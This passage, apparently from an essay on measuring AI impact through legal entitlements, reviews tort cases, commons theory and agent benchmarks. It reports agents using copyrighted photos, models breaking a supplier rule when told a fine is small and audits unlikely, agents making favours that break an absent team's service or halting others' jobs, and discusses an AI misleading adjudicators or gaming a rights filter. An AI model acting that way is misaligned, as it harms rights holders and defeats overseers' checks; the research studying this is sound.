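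The driver disagrees, saying he would have swerved round the vehicle and back into his lane if the car had alerted him. If that is true and the model includes the alert as an option, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not settle the dispute, and say their definition only identifies what it is about. Under negligence law, a court can settle it by asking whether a careful designer would have given the driver that option. An inaction baseline leaves this question out because it compares hitting the fence only with hitting the vehicle.

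This definition depends largely on the default, and Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing it. Without a default, every failure to help would be a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but nothing in the story entitles him to golf clubs. A waiter who gets no tip is in the same causal position. Beckers and colleagues think he is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects them.

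Legal entitlements could supply the default, but they are narrower than custom. A customer ordinarily has no legal duty to tip in either place, so under an entitlement baseline, not tipping would not count as harming the American waiter. An entitlement baseline also needs different defaults for different people. Suppose Ben's vase is about to fall off the conveyor belt, and a robot that has nothing to do with it rolls past. Ben is entitled to have others not break his vase, but he usually has no claim on a stranger to save it. The default therefore has to be what he can claim from this particular robot. If it were simply an intact vase, the robot would count as harming Ben by not catching it.

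Measuring harm against a default level of welfare can also classify careful conduct as harmful. Beckers and colleagues consider a doctor who prescribes the right medicine to a patient who turns out to have a very rare and severe allergy. They say that the doctor harmed the patient, and they criticise a rival definition that finds no harm because it compares the doctor's action with a default action, such as following clinical guidelines. A court applying negligence law would agree that the patient is worse off but would award no damages. Someone measuring what an AI has done to people should count the allergic reaction, but someone teaching it which prescriptions to avoid should not, unless the AI could have tested for the allergy cheaply.

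### Rescue and necessity

Choi notes that, according to some courts, a passer-by owes no duty to rescue a stranger. Suppose a household robot sees a neighbour collapse. It could call an ambulance with almost no effort and might save a life, so failing to call would be negligent under Hand's formula. But in much of the common-law world the formula would not apply, because without a duty there can be no breach. In France and Germany, by contrast, it is a crime for people to withhold help they could easily give.

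An AI trained only on the common-law rule would be scored as having no impact if it let the neighbour die. Many people would find that monstrous, and a designer who agreed would have to reward the call separately. But the rule has an advantage in an impact measure, because an AI with a duty to prevent every harm it could foresee would have a reason to intervene everywhere and to acquire the means to do so. Under the common-law rule, the AI is free to help and is not penalised for help it does not give.

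The exceptions to tort law's rule that there is no general duty to rescue matter more for machines than the rule itself. Choi lists a special relationship, a statute, a contribution to the danger and the voluntary assumption of a duty of care. A robot that left the door open has helped endanger the vase, so it has to protect the vase when the wind rises. A car's driving system has taken control of the car and cannot give it up at speed. The exceptions also bear on whether a baseline should describe safe conduct, as Lindner and colleagues want, or whatever happens by default, as Krakovna's team prefers. Tort law roughly uses the default baseline for strangers and the safe-conduct baseline for anyone already in charge of something dangerous.

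Rescue often requires using somebody else's property. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a 1908 Vermont case, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The boat was wrecked, and the court held that the family could sue because necessity gave them a right to use the dock. Two years later, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota court decided who pays when such use damages the property. A steamship had finished unloading at Vincent's dock when a storm made it dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently but still required the shipowner to pay for the damage.

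Together, the cases replace a property rule with a liability rule while an emergency lasts. The dock's owner loses the power to refuse but keeps the right to compensation. An AI that followed them could break Ben's vase to reach trauma patients even if Ben objected, and its score would still fall by 200. It could not break the vase to earn Ann an extra 250, because that is not an emergency. By the reasoning in *Vincent*, the car that hit the safety fence was entitled to damage it to save the driver from worse harm, but somebody owes the fence's owner for the repair, however carefully the car was driven.

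*Vincent* also separates impact from fault, since a careful actor still owes money. A designer who used only the careful-person baseline would find no damage, because a careful crew would also have stayed at the dock. To measure the damage, the designer has to compare the dock with how it would have been if no ship had been tied to it during the storm. The inaction baseline makes that comparison, so on this one point it gives the legally correct answer.

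Necessity is a risky doctrine to give to a machine, because whoever decides that there is an emergency can override an owner's refusal. Everyone on the lake could see the storm in 1905. If an AI predicts a disaster six months away, the owners of the property it would use may have no way to check the prediction, but there is plenty of time to ask for their permission.

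## Whether AI systems can tell who is entitled to what

Calculating impact with the formula requires knowing who holds each right, what the right forbids and whether the holder has agreed. So far, we have assumed that the robot knows the vase is Ben's. In practice, an AI would have to recognise who owns what, predict how a court would treat a dispute, and act on the answer while somebody is pressing it to finish a job. Researchers have tested all three abilities, mostly separately, and an AI that does well at one may do badly at another.

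### Recognising what belongs to whom

A robot can't see who owns an object, so it has to infer it. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built an early robot that did this mainly by listening to people. They observed that if someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!" when a robot reaches for a mug, the robot can learn that Casey owns the mug, that it may not pick the mug up, and that the first fact is the reason for the second. The robot therefore stored a probability that each person owned each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and general rules, such as not throwing away anything that has an owner. If it was 75% sure that somebody owned a wallet, it rated throwing the wallet away as 75% likely to break that rule, and left the wallet alone if that figure exceeded a threshold set by the user.

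The robot could work out rules from examples of what people had allowed and forbidden. It could also work backwards from a rule to an owner, using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(\text{owned} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned})\; P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's model gives the wallet a 50% chance of having an owner, and someone forbids the robot to throw it away. If the model includes no other reason for such an order, $P(\text{forbidden})$ is also 0.5, and the probability of an owner rises to 1. If a second, unrelated rule also had a 50% chance of forbidding this, $P(\text{forbidden})$ would be 0.75, and the probability of an owner would rise only to two thirds.

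Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks and three people, averaging the results over 100 trials. After learning who owned half the blocks, the system used the position and colour of the rest, and who had last handled them, to guess their owners with 90% accuracy. When it had to learn the rules while throwing blocks away, it made about 6 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed.

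Tan and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot. After one user stopped it from throwing away an object and said the object was his, the robot refused a second user's order to throw it away. But when the second user claimed to be the sole owner, the robot obeyed, so the system does not protect owners against someone who lies about ownership. The researchers listed other gaps, including borrowed objects and conflicts between rules.

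Language models have far more background knowledge about ownership. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, compared the models' judgements with people's in 42 scenarios, each with two to four claimants. For example, one person sells another's property without permission, a group splits up and has to divide its belongings, or someone makes a new object out of another person's material. The researchers recruited 108 people in China and asked each of 24 model configurations about every scenario five times. Each answer divided 100 points among the claimants.

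The similarity of two answers is the share of points that they allocate in the same way. Splits of 70–30 and 40–60, for example, have a similarity of 0.7. The average similarity was 0.698 between a person and a model, 0.700 between two people, and 0.829 between two models. The models therefore matched a person's view about as well as another randomly chosen person did, but two people allocated 30% of the points differently on average.

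Models also divided ownership more evenly than people did. Xiao and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one claimant gets everything and 1 when all get equal shares. The average was 0.788 for models and 0.506 for people, which with two claimants would mean splits of roughly 76–24 and 89–11. A court would usually name one owner of a disputed object, and might order that person to compensate the other. An AI that gives everyone a share still has to decide whose permission it needs. If it asks all of them, it will waste some time but probably won't wrong anybody.

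The even splits can also hide a disagreement. In one scenario, a couple shared a tent that one of them had bought. One group of people gave the buyer about half the points and another gave the buyer all 100, while the models gave about 70. In another scenario, someone uncovered a piece of amber but lost it to a wave before picking it up, and somebody else found it later. People typically gave the later finder all 100 points. The models split into two groups, one giving the later finder about 40 points and the other about 70.

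People and models differed most clearly over the value of materials. In one scenario, somebody wove a toy rabbit from another person's grass, and in a related one, somebody made a necklace from another person's gold. People gave the necklace maker 43.13 fewer points than the rabbit maker, but models gave the necklace maker only 21.04 fewer. An AI with the models' intuitions might therefore accept the necklace maker's permission when people would side with the owner of the gold. However, the objects differed in more than their material, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of value.

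Xiao and colleagues tested intuitions rather than legal correctness. Their instructions asked for judgements based on the facts alone, without explicitly relying on legal precedents, so a model could match people's answers perfectly and still get the law wrong. They also did not test whether a model that names the right owner would then ask that owner's permission.

Some claims are purely local, such as who sits in which chair, and a newcomer has to learn them by watching. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated cafés and shops where everyone is subject to a hidden rule and a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so knowing ordinary manners doesn't help. One type forbids using certain doors, and another requires people to queue in a zigzag. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and then has to run errands without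 breaking it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. The best human performance on each rule averaged 88%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule raised its success rate to 90.7%. NormGym measures how well AI systems learn customs, not law, but this last result is an argument for using law as the baseline, since an AI can read most legal rules.

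The models learned mainly from their own violations and very little from others' behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol held a mistaken idea of the rule while others made 173 moves that contradicted it, and revised it only after being penalised itself. An AI that learned about entitlements this way would have to violate people's rights to discover them.

### Predicting the ruling

An AI may know that the vase is Ben's and still not know whether it was careless to leave the door open, or whether an emergency justified breaking the vase. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, suggest that an AI should answer such questions by predicting how an adjudicator would rule. On their definition, a behaviour respects human rights if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. They imagine a system of courts and a specialised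 international agency, with a convention that lists the protected rights. The negative rights in the title protect people from interference, as the rights to life and property do, whereas positive rights entitle people to something, such as an education.

The proposal is the closest published work to the entitlement baseline, although it covers only human rights and aims to constrain an AI rather than measure its impact. Before acting, the AI describes its plan and the circumstances to a trained predictor. The predictor estimates how likely the plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be, and combines the two into an expected penalty. The AI discards any plan whose expected penalty exceeds a threshold, and subtracts the expected penalty from the reward for each remaining plan. The threshold has to be slightly above zero, because almost every action carries some risk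 and an AI that accepted none could do almost nothing.

Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty for a violation at $-R_{\max}/p$, where $R_{\max}$ is the most reward that the task can earn. They describe $p$ as the minimum probability with which the AI should respect the right, but the formula works only if $p$ is the highest chance of a violation that the designer will tolerate. If $R_{\max}$ is 100 and the designer tolerates a 1% chance, the penalty is 10,000 points. A plan that earns 100 points with a 2% chance of a violation then has an expected value of 100 − 200 = −100, so the AI does better by doing nothing. If $p$ were 99%, as their description implies, the penalty would be only about 101 points, and the same plan would be worth about 98.

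If the task's reward has an upper limit, the formula gives a value for the extra penalty that Calabresi and Melamed called undefinable, with $p$ as the tolerated risk. Some tasks have no upper limit, such as Bajgar and Horenovsky's example of an AI that has to maximise the number of its owner's happy descendants. A designer could impose a limit by compressing the scale, so that 100 descendants earn 90 points and 1,000 earn 99, but this changes which gambles the AI takes. The owner may prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100, but the AI would value these at about 25 and 45 points and choose the second.

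The predictor also needs examples to learn from. The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments, but the defendants in past cases are mainly people, organisations and governments, which may not do the kinds of harm that an AI would. Bajgar and Horenovsky would add statutes, legal commentary, human supervisors' ratings of the AI's behaviour, and further examples from private firms hired to estimate what the adjudicators would decide. They assume that future systems will foresee the consequences of their actions well and give reliable probabilities. They also assume that someone will find a way to translate an AI's internal plans into a form the predictor can assess, which they consider an open problem.

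Courts' decisions are already fairly predictable. *DRAssist* (2025) cites earlier systems that correctly predicted 83% of individual judges' decisions in US Supreme Court cases and an average of 75% of outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Language models have a mixed record. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes their results on European and Swiss cases, without examples to learn from, as promising but still behind those of systems trained for the task. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that on Indian Supreme Court cases, language models were better than older methods at identifying the relevant statutes but worse at predicting outcomes, and that their answers showed gender and religious bias.

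*Judge AI* (2026) cites a study in which language models outperformed human experts at predicting Brazilian appeals, but also a 2024 study in which models fabricated answers to 58% to 88% of legal queries. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes such predictions as increasingly accurate, so the older figures probably understate what current models can do.

Even so, an AI that has to predict a ruling before it acts faces a harder task than many of these systems did. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention the criticism that one early system used documents the court had released with its decision. A court's account of the facts often leans towards the result it is about to announce, and an AI that is still considering a plan has no such account. On the other hand, the cases that reach a court tend to be hard. Most of a household robot's questions are easier, such as whether it may smash Ben's vase for fun.

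Another weakness of the proposal is that it rewards an AI whenever the adjudicators approve, so the AI can gain by misleading them as well as by behaving properly. Bajgar and Horenovsky consider this one of the main open problems. They sketch a remedy in which the AI predicts the consequences of its plan, and a random draw then determines whether it carries the plan out. If it does, reviewers check the prediction's accuracy. If it doesn't, a later, better-equipped panel judges the plan, and the AI has had no opportunity to influence that panel through its actions. Bajgar and Horenovsky would also let adjudicators revise old rulings, so an AI that hid a violation would risk having later, more capable adjudicators discover it.

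An AI whose best plan fails the test may also look for the most similar plan that passes, and so respect the wording of a right while defeating its purpose. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore want respect for rights to be part of the AI's training goal. An AI whose only goal was the task would have a reason to trick a separate filter that blocked bad plans. When the AI is unsure how the adjudicators would rule, it should choose a course they have clearly approved, ask a human, or do nothing if that is safe. Doing nothing is not safe for a car on a motorway.

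### Obeying the law at work

An AI that can answer legal questions correctly may still break the law when it isn't asked about the law. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested this with copyright, an entitlement that forbids others to reproduce a work without permission. Agents based on 11 models had to choose a photograph for a website, a T-shirt or a pitch to investors, and every task had a lawful solution. Half of the 200 photographs were in the public domain and half belonged to a commercial picture library. The researchers paired similar-looking photographs from the two groups, but an agent could tell which was which by reading the copyright notice attached to each file.

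When the instructions did not mention copyright, the agents picked a protected photograph in 38% to 50% of runs. Choosing at random would have given about 50%, so some agents did hardly better than chance. A comparison group of 176 people did only slightly better than the agents, averaging 36%. When the instructions asked for respect for intellectual property, the people's rate fell to between 0% and 7%, while the agents' rates fell only to between 10% and 25%.

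Hui and colleagues also gave the agents a hurried instruction not to worry about licences. The rate rose to as much as 67% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the proprietary models, it fell below the rate under neutral instructions, perhaps because mentioning licences made these models more likely to take them into account.

Hui and colleagues then read the records of 100 violations. In about 45% of them, the agent had never opened the copyright notice. This is careless by Learned Hand's test, since opening the notice takes almost no effort. In about a quarter, the agent had read the notice and used the photograph anyway. Some of these agents had lost track of which files were protected, while others reasoned that a photograph in the project folder must already have a licence. The second group got the consent term of the formula wrong, because a client who puts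 a file in a folder cannot give permission on the photographer's behalf.

Giving AI systems the text of the law may not help much. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ordinary requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under European Union rules, such as those on data protection or discrimination. The share of lawful responses ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the relevant legal text to Gemini's instructions made a negligible difference. The test is rough, because in the worst category only about 30% of trials used the necessary tool and the researchers discarded the rest. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could consult regularly updated databases of law, but on this evidence access to the text would not be enough.

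Knowing the penalty can even make models comply less often. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and buy toner. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt included the requirement but no fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time. When it also included a fine of $2,400 and the information that an audit was unlikely, five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%.

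The fine equals the saving, so breaking the rule pays whenever the violation might go undetected. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they had begun to treat the fine as a price. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, mentioning the fine turned a prohibition into something like a liability rule. Designers who want an AI to respect an owner's refusal may therefore do better not to tell it what a violation costs.

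Ignorance of the rule does not explain these results. In 96% of the more than 6,000 violations across all the experiments, which also included pressure from managers and colleagues, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning. The models' compliance across these experiments ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

### Favours that harm an absent team

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) directly tests a penalty on harm to third parties. Two language-model agents work on separate tasks in a shared set of files. Each can edit only the files it owns and has to ask a reviewer for any other change. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer becomes unavailable, which leaves one agent stuck. The other can still help by making the change in its own file, but it gains nothing by doing so. In the risky tasks, the obvious way to help breaks an absent team's service, but there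 is also a safe way.

Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of the favours on risky tasks harmed the absent team. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if the team's service failed its tests and passed them again once they reversed the favour. When the warm-up tasks were safe, the harmful share was 75.2% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but zero for Claude-Sonnet-5.5.

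Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies on a single model, GPT-6-Luna, in 20 runs of 10 risky tasks each. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 34 harmful and 43 safe favours per 100 tasks without the penalty, and about 17 harmful and 54 safe favours with it. They also tried telling the agents, after something had broken, either which files had changed or which exact change was responsible.

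| Remedy | All favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Feedback listing changed files | 82.5 | 21.0 | 61.5 |
| Feedback identifying the cause | 87.0 | 18.0 | 69.0 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and safe favours became more common, so the agents were not simply refusing to help. Feedback that identified the cause reduced harm almost as much and preserved more of the help. With the penalty, 17% of tasks still ended in harm that the agents could have avoided. In a separate test, telling agents to edit only what their own tasks required stopped all favours, including the safe ones.

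Deciding which interests to protect is the hardest part of an entitlement baseline, and the experiment left it out because the researchers had already chosen the interests and written tests for them. A simple record of ownership would not have identified the harm, because every agent edited only its own files, much as the man with the haystack built on his own land. The absent team had an interest in a working service, but whether a court would protect that interest would depend on what the teams had agreed. If both teams belonged to the same company, they would probably have no legal claim against each other.

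## Resources that nobody owns

An AI can respect everyone's property rights and still ruin something nobody owns. Suppose Ann's AI runs a fishing boat and finds a remote bay with 100 tonnes of fish. Nobody owns the fish, no law limits the catch, and the AI earns 1 point for each tonne it catches. For simplicity, the stock can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 tonnes. As long as some fish remain, they can breed back to any of these levels, and the bay stays full if the AI does nothing.

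The AI could bring about all five levels from a full bay, by fishing or waiting, but only one from an empty bay. Relative reachability, which counts lost possibilities, therefore gives a deviation of 4/5 for taking everything and zero for leaving 25 tonnes to breed. The entitlement baseline gives zero for both because neither catch infringes anyone's rights.

| Catch | Total under the entitlement baseline | Deviation under relative reachability | Total under relative reachability, λ = 50 |
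|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 100 | 0.8 | 60 |
| 75 tonnes | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the entitlement baseline, the AI empties the bay. With relative reachability it leaves a breeding stock, provided λ is above about 31.

The older measure can also fail to protect the bay. Suppose a second boat will take whatever Ann's boat leaves. The bay would then be empty by the end of the season even if Ann's AI did nothing, so emptying it counts as zero deviation from the inaction baseline. The AI on the second boat can make the same calculation, so both score zero even though together they take all the fish. This kind of race is the usual worry about open fisheries, so a physical baseline protects the bay mainly when no other boat is fishing there.

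### Which shared resources the law protects

Few resources are as unprotected as this bay. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes communities that preserved shared resources without a private owner or a government in charge. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule of 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Many readers of Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which herders add cattle to an open pasture until they ruin it, had concluded that all such resources would be ruined.

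Edella Schlager and Ostrom explained the difference in 1992 by splitting ownership into five rights: to enter a place, to take things from it, to manage it, to keep others out, and to sell or lease the rights to manage and exclude. In Hardin's pasture, everybody may enter and graze animals, but nobody may set rules or turn anyone away. The villagers of Törbel could do both as a group. An entitlement baseline can record the group as the holder of such rights as easily as it records Ben as the owner of a vase.

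| Kind of resource | Example | Who can refuse permission | Covered by an entitlement baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Fish that no state or treaty regulates | Nobody | No |
| Jointly managed commons | A village pasture | The group of users | Yes, if courts recognise the group's rules |
| Public property | A city park | A public body | Yes |
| Public trust | The bed of a navigable lake in the United States | The state, as trustee | Yes, and the state's own consent has limits |

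Courts do not recognise every commons. Schlager and Ostrom discuss the lobster fishers of Maine, who divided the coast into territories and defended them against outsiders, although state law gave them no right to do so. An AI that learned people's entitlements from the statutes could set traps in one of these territories and have its impact measured as zero.

The public trust protects a resource more than ordinary ownership does. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the US Supreme Court let Illinois take back part of the Lake Michigan bed that its legislature had granted to a railway, because the state held that land in trust for the public. The formula treats this as a case of inalienability, so an official's "yes" must not raise the consent term to 1.

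Access can also come with a duty. The Nordic "right of everyone" lets people roam the countryside whoever owns it. Karhu (2025), in *The Future of Property Law*, treats it as both a right and a duty, since walkers must not harm nature or other walkers. A designer could likewise give a berry-picking robot a penalty for damaging the forest, even where the berries are free to all. But Karhu argues that the principles of property law in general have "enabled and legitimised the overuse of natural resources". On that view, the zero in the fishing example is a normal result of property law.

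### Animals and people who do not exist yet

In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a hunter chased a fox across unowned land in New York, and another man killed it and carried it off. The court held that the fox belonged to the man who killed it, because chasing a wild animal does not make it one's property. Measuring an AI's impact by this rule gives the odd result that killing the fox has no impact, while taking the carcass from whoever killed it has the full impact of a theft.

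Conservation law fills part of the gap. The US Endangered Species Act, for example, forbids people to kill listed animals, and a designer could record the state as the holder of that prohibition. Harm to an unlisted animal in an unprotected place would still not count.

Future people cannot own anything, agree to anything or sue. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of later generations as well as their own. Such a ruling gives future people a representative in court, but an AI that is about to cut down a tree still has nobody who can consent for them.

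The gap matters most for resources that nobody has reached yet. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman (2025) imagines that in 1700 the world's other major powers had signed a treaty giving England the whole galaxy outside the Earth in exchange for parts of Canada. Neyman thinks people today should reject such a treaty, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. He proposes a superintelligent AI that keeps the peace and also blocks early claims to space. A commenter on the essay pointed out that disputes on Earth could fall back on present property rights, but unclaimed resources have no comparable fallback. An entitlement baseline has the same problem. If the law let the first claim stand, the first AI to seize an asteroid would get an impact score of zero, and every other AI would then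 be penalised for touching it.

### Inputs with unsettled ownership

AI also creates new disputes over things that few people had bothered to claim. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, call them contestable inputs. People posted text and pictures online for years while the rules on reusing them remained vague, and then AI companies found they needed the material for training. The New York Times sued OpenAI, which replied that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright. The Authors Alliance reported in November 2026 that the combined suits of authors and news publishers were still pending. Beraja and Yuchtman suspect that the companies were counting on courts to approve what they had already done.

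Their other cases are at earlier stages. Delivery drones need the airspace just above cities, which has few detailed rules, and cities may respond with zoning. The testing company 23andMe gave the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline access to its customers' genetic data in 2018, and it is unclear whether such data belong to the customers or the company. AI searches for new drugs may raise the value of organisms from deep-sea trenches outside any country's waters. A United Nations treaty on the high seas, in force since January 2026, has rules for sharing the benefits from these organisms.

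When ownership is uncertain, an AI could multiply the weight of a right by the probability that a court will recognise it. A 30% chance of a right with a weight of 1,000 would mean a penalty of 300. This discourages the AI from treating unsettled ownership as permission to act. It doesn't help with the bay, because everybody agrees that no right exists there.

Automated crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, strain a different kind of shared resource. Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site, offers openly licensed images to anyone. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, that bots made up 65% of its most expensive traffic. People mostly ask for popular pages, which nearby servers keep ready, but crawlers also request obscure ones that the main data centres have to supply. According to *Mining the commons*, an article in Internet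 Policy Review, the bandwidth used for downloading images and video had risen by 50% since January 2024. Other sites are affected too. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, gives figures from the data company 51Degrees that also show visits by AI harvesting bots rising more than 60% in a year.

The images are free to use, but the foundation owns or rents the servers, so an entitlement baseline could count requests beyond what the foundation permits. The foundation would have to publish a limit that a crawler can read. It has gone further and sold high-volume access to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* finds these deals uncomfortably close to enclosure, the historical fencing-off of shared land for private gain, and Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, describes similar pressure on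 open libraries, software collections and scientific archives. Once an operator restricts access, it has a right that the AI can respect, but ordinary readers may have lost some of the access that made the resource worth protecting.

### Experiments with shared resources

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates a commons that can survive or collapse. Agents gather apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain and more slowly as a river gets dirty. Each agent has a marked territory. Three experienced agents follow five rules. These include not taking apples from someone else's territory and, for agents in the role of cleaner, cleaning the river once it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watches them and updates the probability it assigns to each of 68 possible rules.

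Within 300 steps the newcomer became confident of about 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. For instance, it sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was very dirty, because the others kept the river clean and so never moved under those conditions. Following the rules kept damage to the apple fields low and let the agents collect more apples. Without the rules, the fields soon stopped regrowing.

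Forbidding agents to pick apples where few were left had little effect, but requiring them to clean the river had a large one. This is a difficulty for an entitlement baseline, which consists almost entirely of prohibitions. Duties were also harder to pass on. When newcomers replaced agents that had "died", the group kept its prohibitions even if agents lived only 50 steps, but forgot its duties even if they lived 600.

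Language model agents can mismanage a shared resource in other ways. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 4 to 16 researchers were each given an AI agent, and all the agents shared one overnight computing budget. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but the budget was 100 million. The budget had an owner, but no agent had a fixed share of it. Agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent serving everyone achieved 64% and 32%, respectively.

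Part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Some models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement. GPT and Qwen agents did this about 4 to 7 times per run and Opus 5 never did, according to an AI judge whose ratings had not been checked against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A penalty for crossing other users' claims would therefore have applied to behaviour that tended to accompany better group results, and not to the idle agents.

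Existing claims were also an obstacle in another of their tests, in which a clinic was fully booked and an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, they had usually offered a later day instead of moving anyone. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit and to act on information from other callers raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. Success also required rebooking the displaced patient, so the improvement did not come from leaving that patient without an appointment.

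*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) examines a failure in which agents leave shared capacity unused, though none of them takes too much. Nine agents choose between two services. If at least six go to the first and at least two to the second, the group completes eight jobs, the maximum. If the agents choose independently, all with the same probability of picking the first service, the best they can expect is an average of 7.4 jobs. In two of the models tested, groups did much better when each agent received its own random number than when all nine received the same one, although the overall rate of choosing each service hardly changed. Agents with identical information tended to crowd into one service and leave places free in the other. Limits on how much each agent could take would not have helped, because the agents needed a way to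 tell who should go where.

### Enough for others, quotas and trustees

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the classic defence of private property, John Locke argued that people could acquire unowned things by working on them, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. This condition is usually called the proviso. In his example, a man who drinks from a river harms nobody because the whole river remains.

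The proviso can become a penalty. Suppose the people around the bay need 40 tonnes of fish this season and another 25 must stay to breed, so that 65 tonnes is enough. If $L$ is the amount left after the AI has fished and $w$ the penalty per missing tonne, the AI loses

$$w \cdot \max(0,\; 65 - L)$$

With $w$ above 1, each tonne beyond the first 35 adds more penalty than reward, so the AI stops at 35. This is better than the result under relative reachability, which let the AI take 75 tonnes and leave the neighbours short until the stock recovered.

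Anyone applying this formula has to decide who the others are and how much is enough for them. Robert Nozick showed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this is difficult when a resource does not grow back. Whoever takes the last barrel of oil leaves nothing for the next person. Whoever took the barrel before it left only one that nobody could rightfully take, which is no better than leaving nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier barrel, so if later generations count, nobody may take even the first. Nozick preferred a weaker condition, that others be no worse off than if the resource had stayed open to all. Testing that condition requires a comparison with a hypothetical world, and he left open how to set the baseline.

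The second boat is a problem here too. If it will take everything Ann's AI leaves, $L$ will be zero at the end of the season whatever Ann's AI does, so holding back won't improve the AI's score. A quota solves this because the score then depends on the boat's own catch. If a regulator divided the 35 spare tonnes equally, each boat could take 17.5, and an AI would lose points for every tonne above that. Several countries manage fisheries with quotas of this kind. The entitlement baseline then works as intended, because a boat that exceeds its quota infringes a right. This approach requires estimates of the stock, reliable records of the catch, and an authority that can bind both boats. It also requires a fair division, and whoever is fishing when the authority hands out quotas has an advantage over those who arrive later.

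Trustees are more promising where the affected parties can't speak for themselves. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, and two people act on its behalf, one nominated by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes. In the formula, the river holds entitlements and its representatives supply the consent term. For this to work, an AI needs a named trustee it can reach, a stated mandate, and a weight for each kind of damage. A trustee may still agree to something that those it represents would have refused.

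Paliskara and colleagues tested something like a trustee by adding an agent with no jobs of its own to lead the team and telling it to rank the jobs by value. With four or eight users, these teams outperformed even the single agent that served everyone. In a related test, agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. Opus 5's agents did about as well without a leader if they all knew the release manager's order of priority. So a clear public rule may sometimes be enough, though both experiments relied on somebody having the authority to set priorities.

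### Boundaries without property law

Another group of proposals protects people directly, without asking what they own. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defines the boundary of a living thing in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) and lists the problem of impact measures among those he hopes the definition will help to solve. He divides the world into the inside of the living thing, $V$, the parts of its boundary through which it acts, $A$, the parts through which it perceives, $P$, and the environment, $E$. A breach from outside, which he calls infiltration, is

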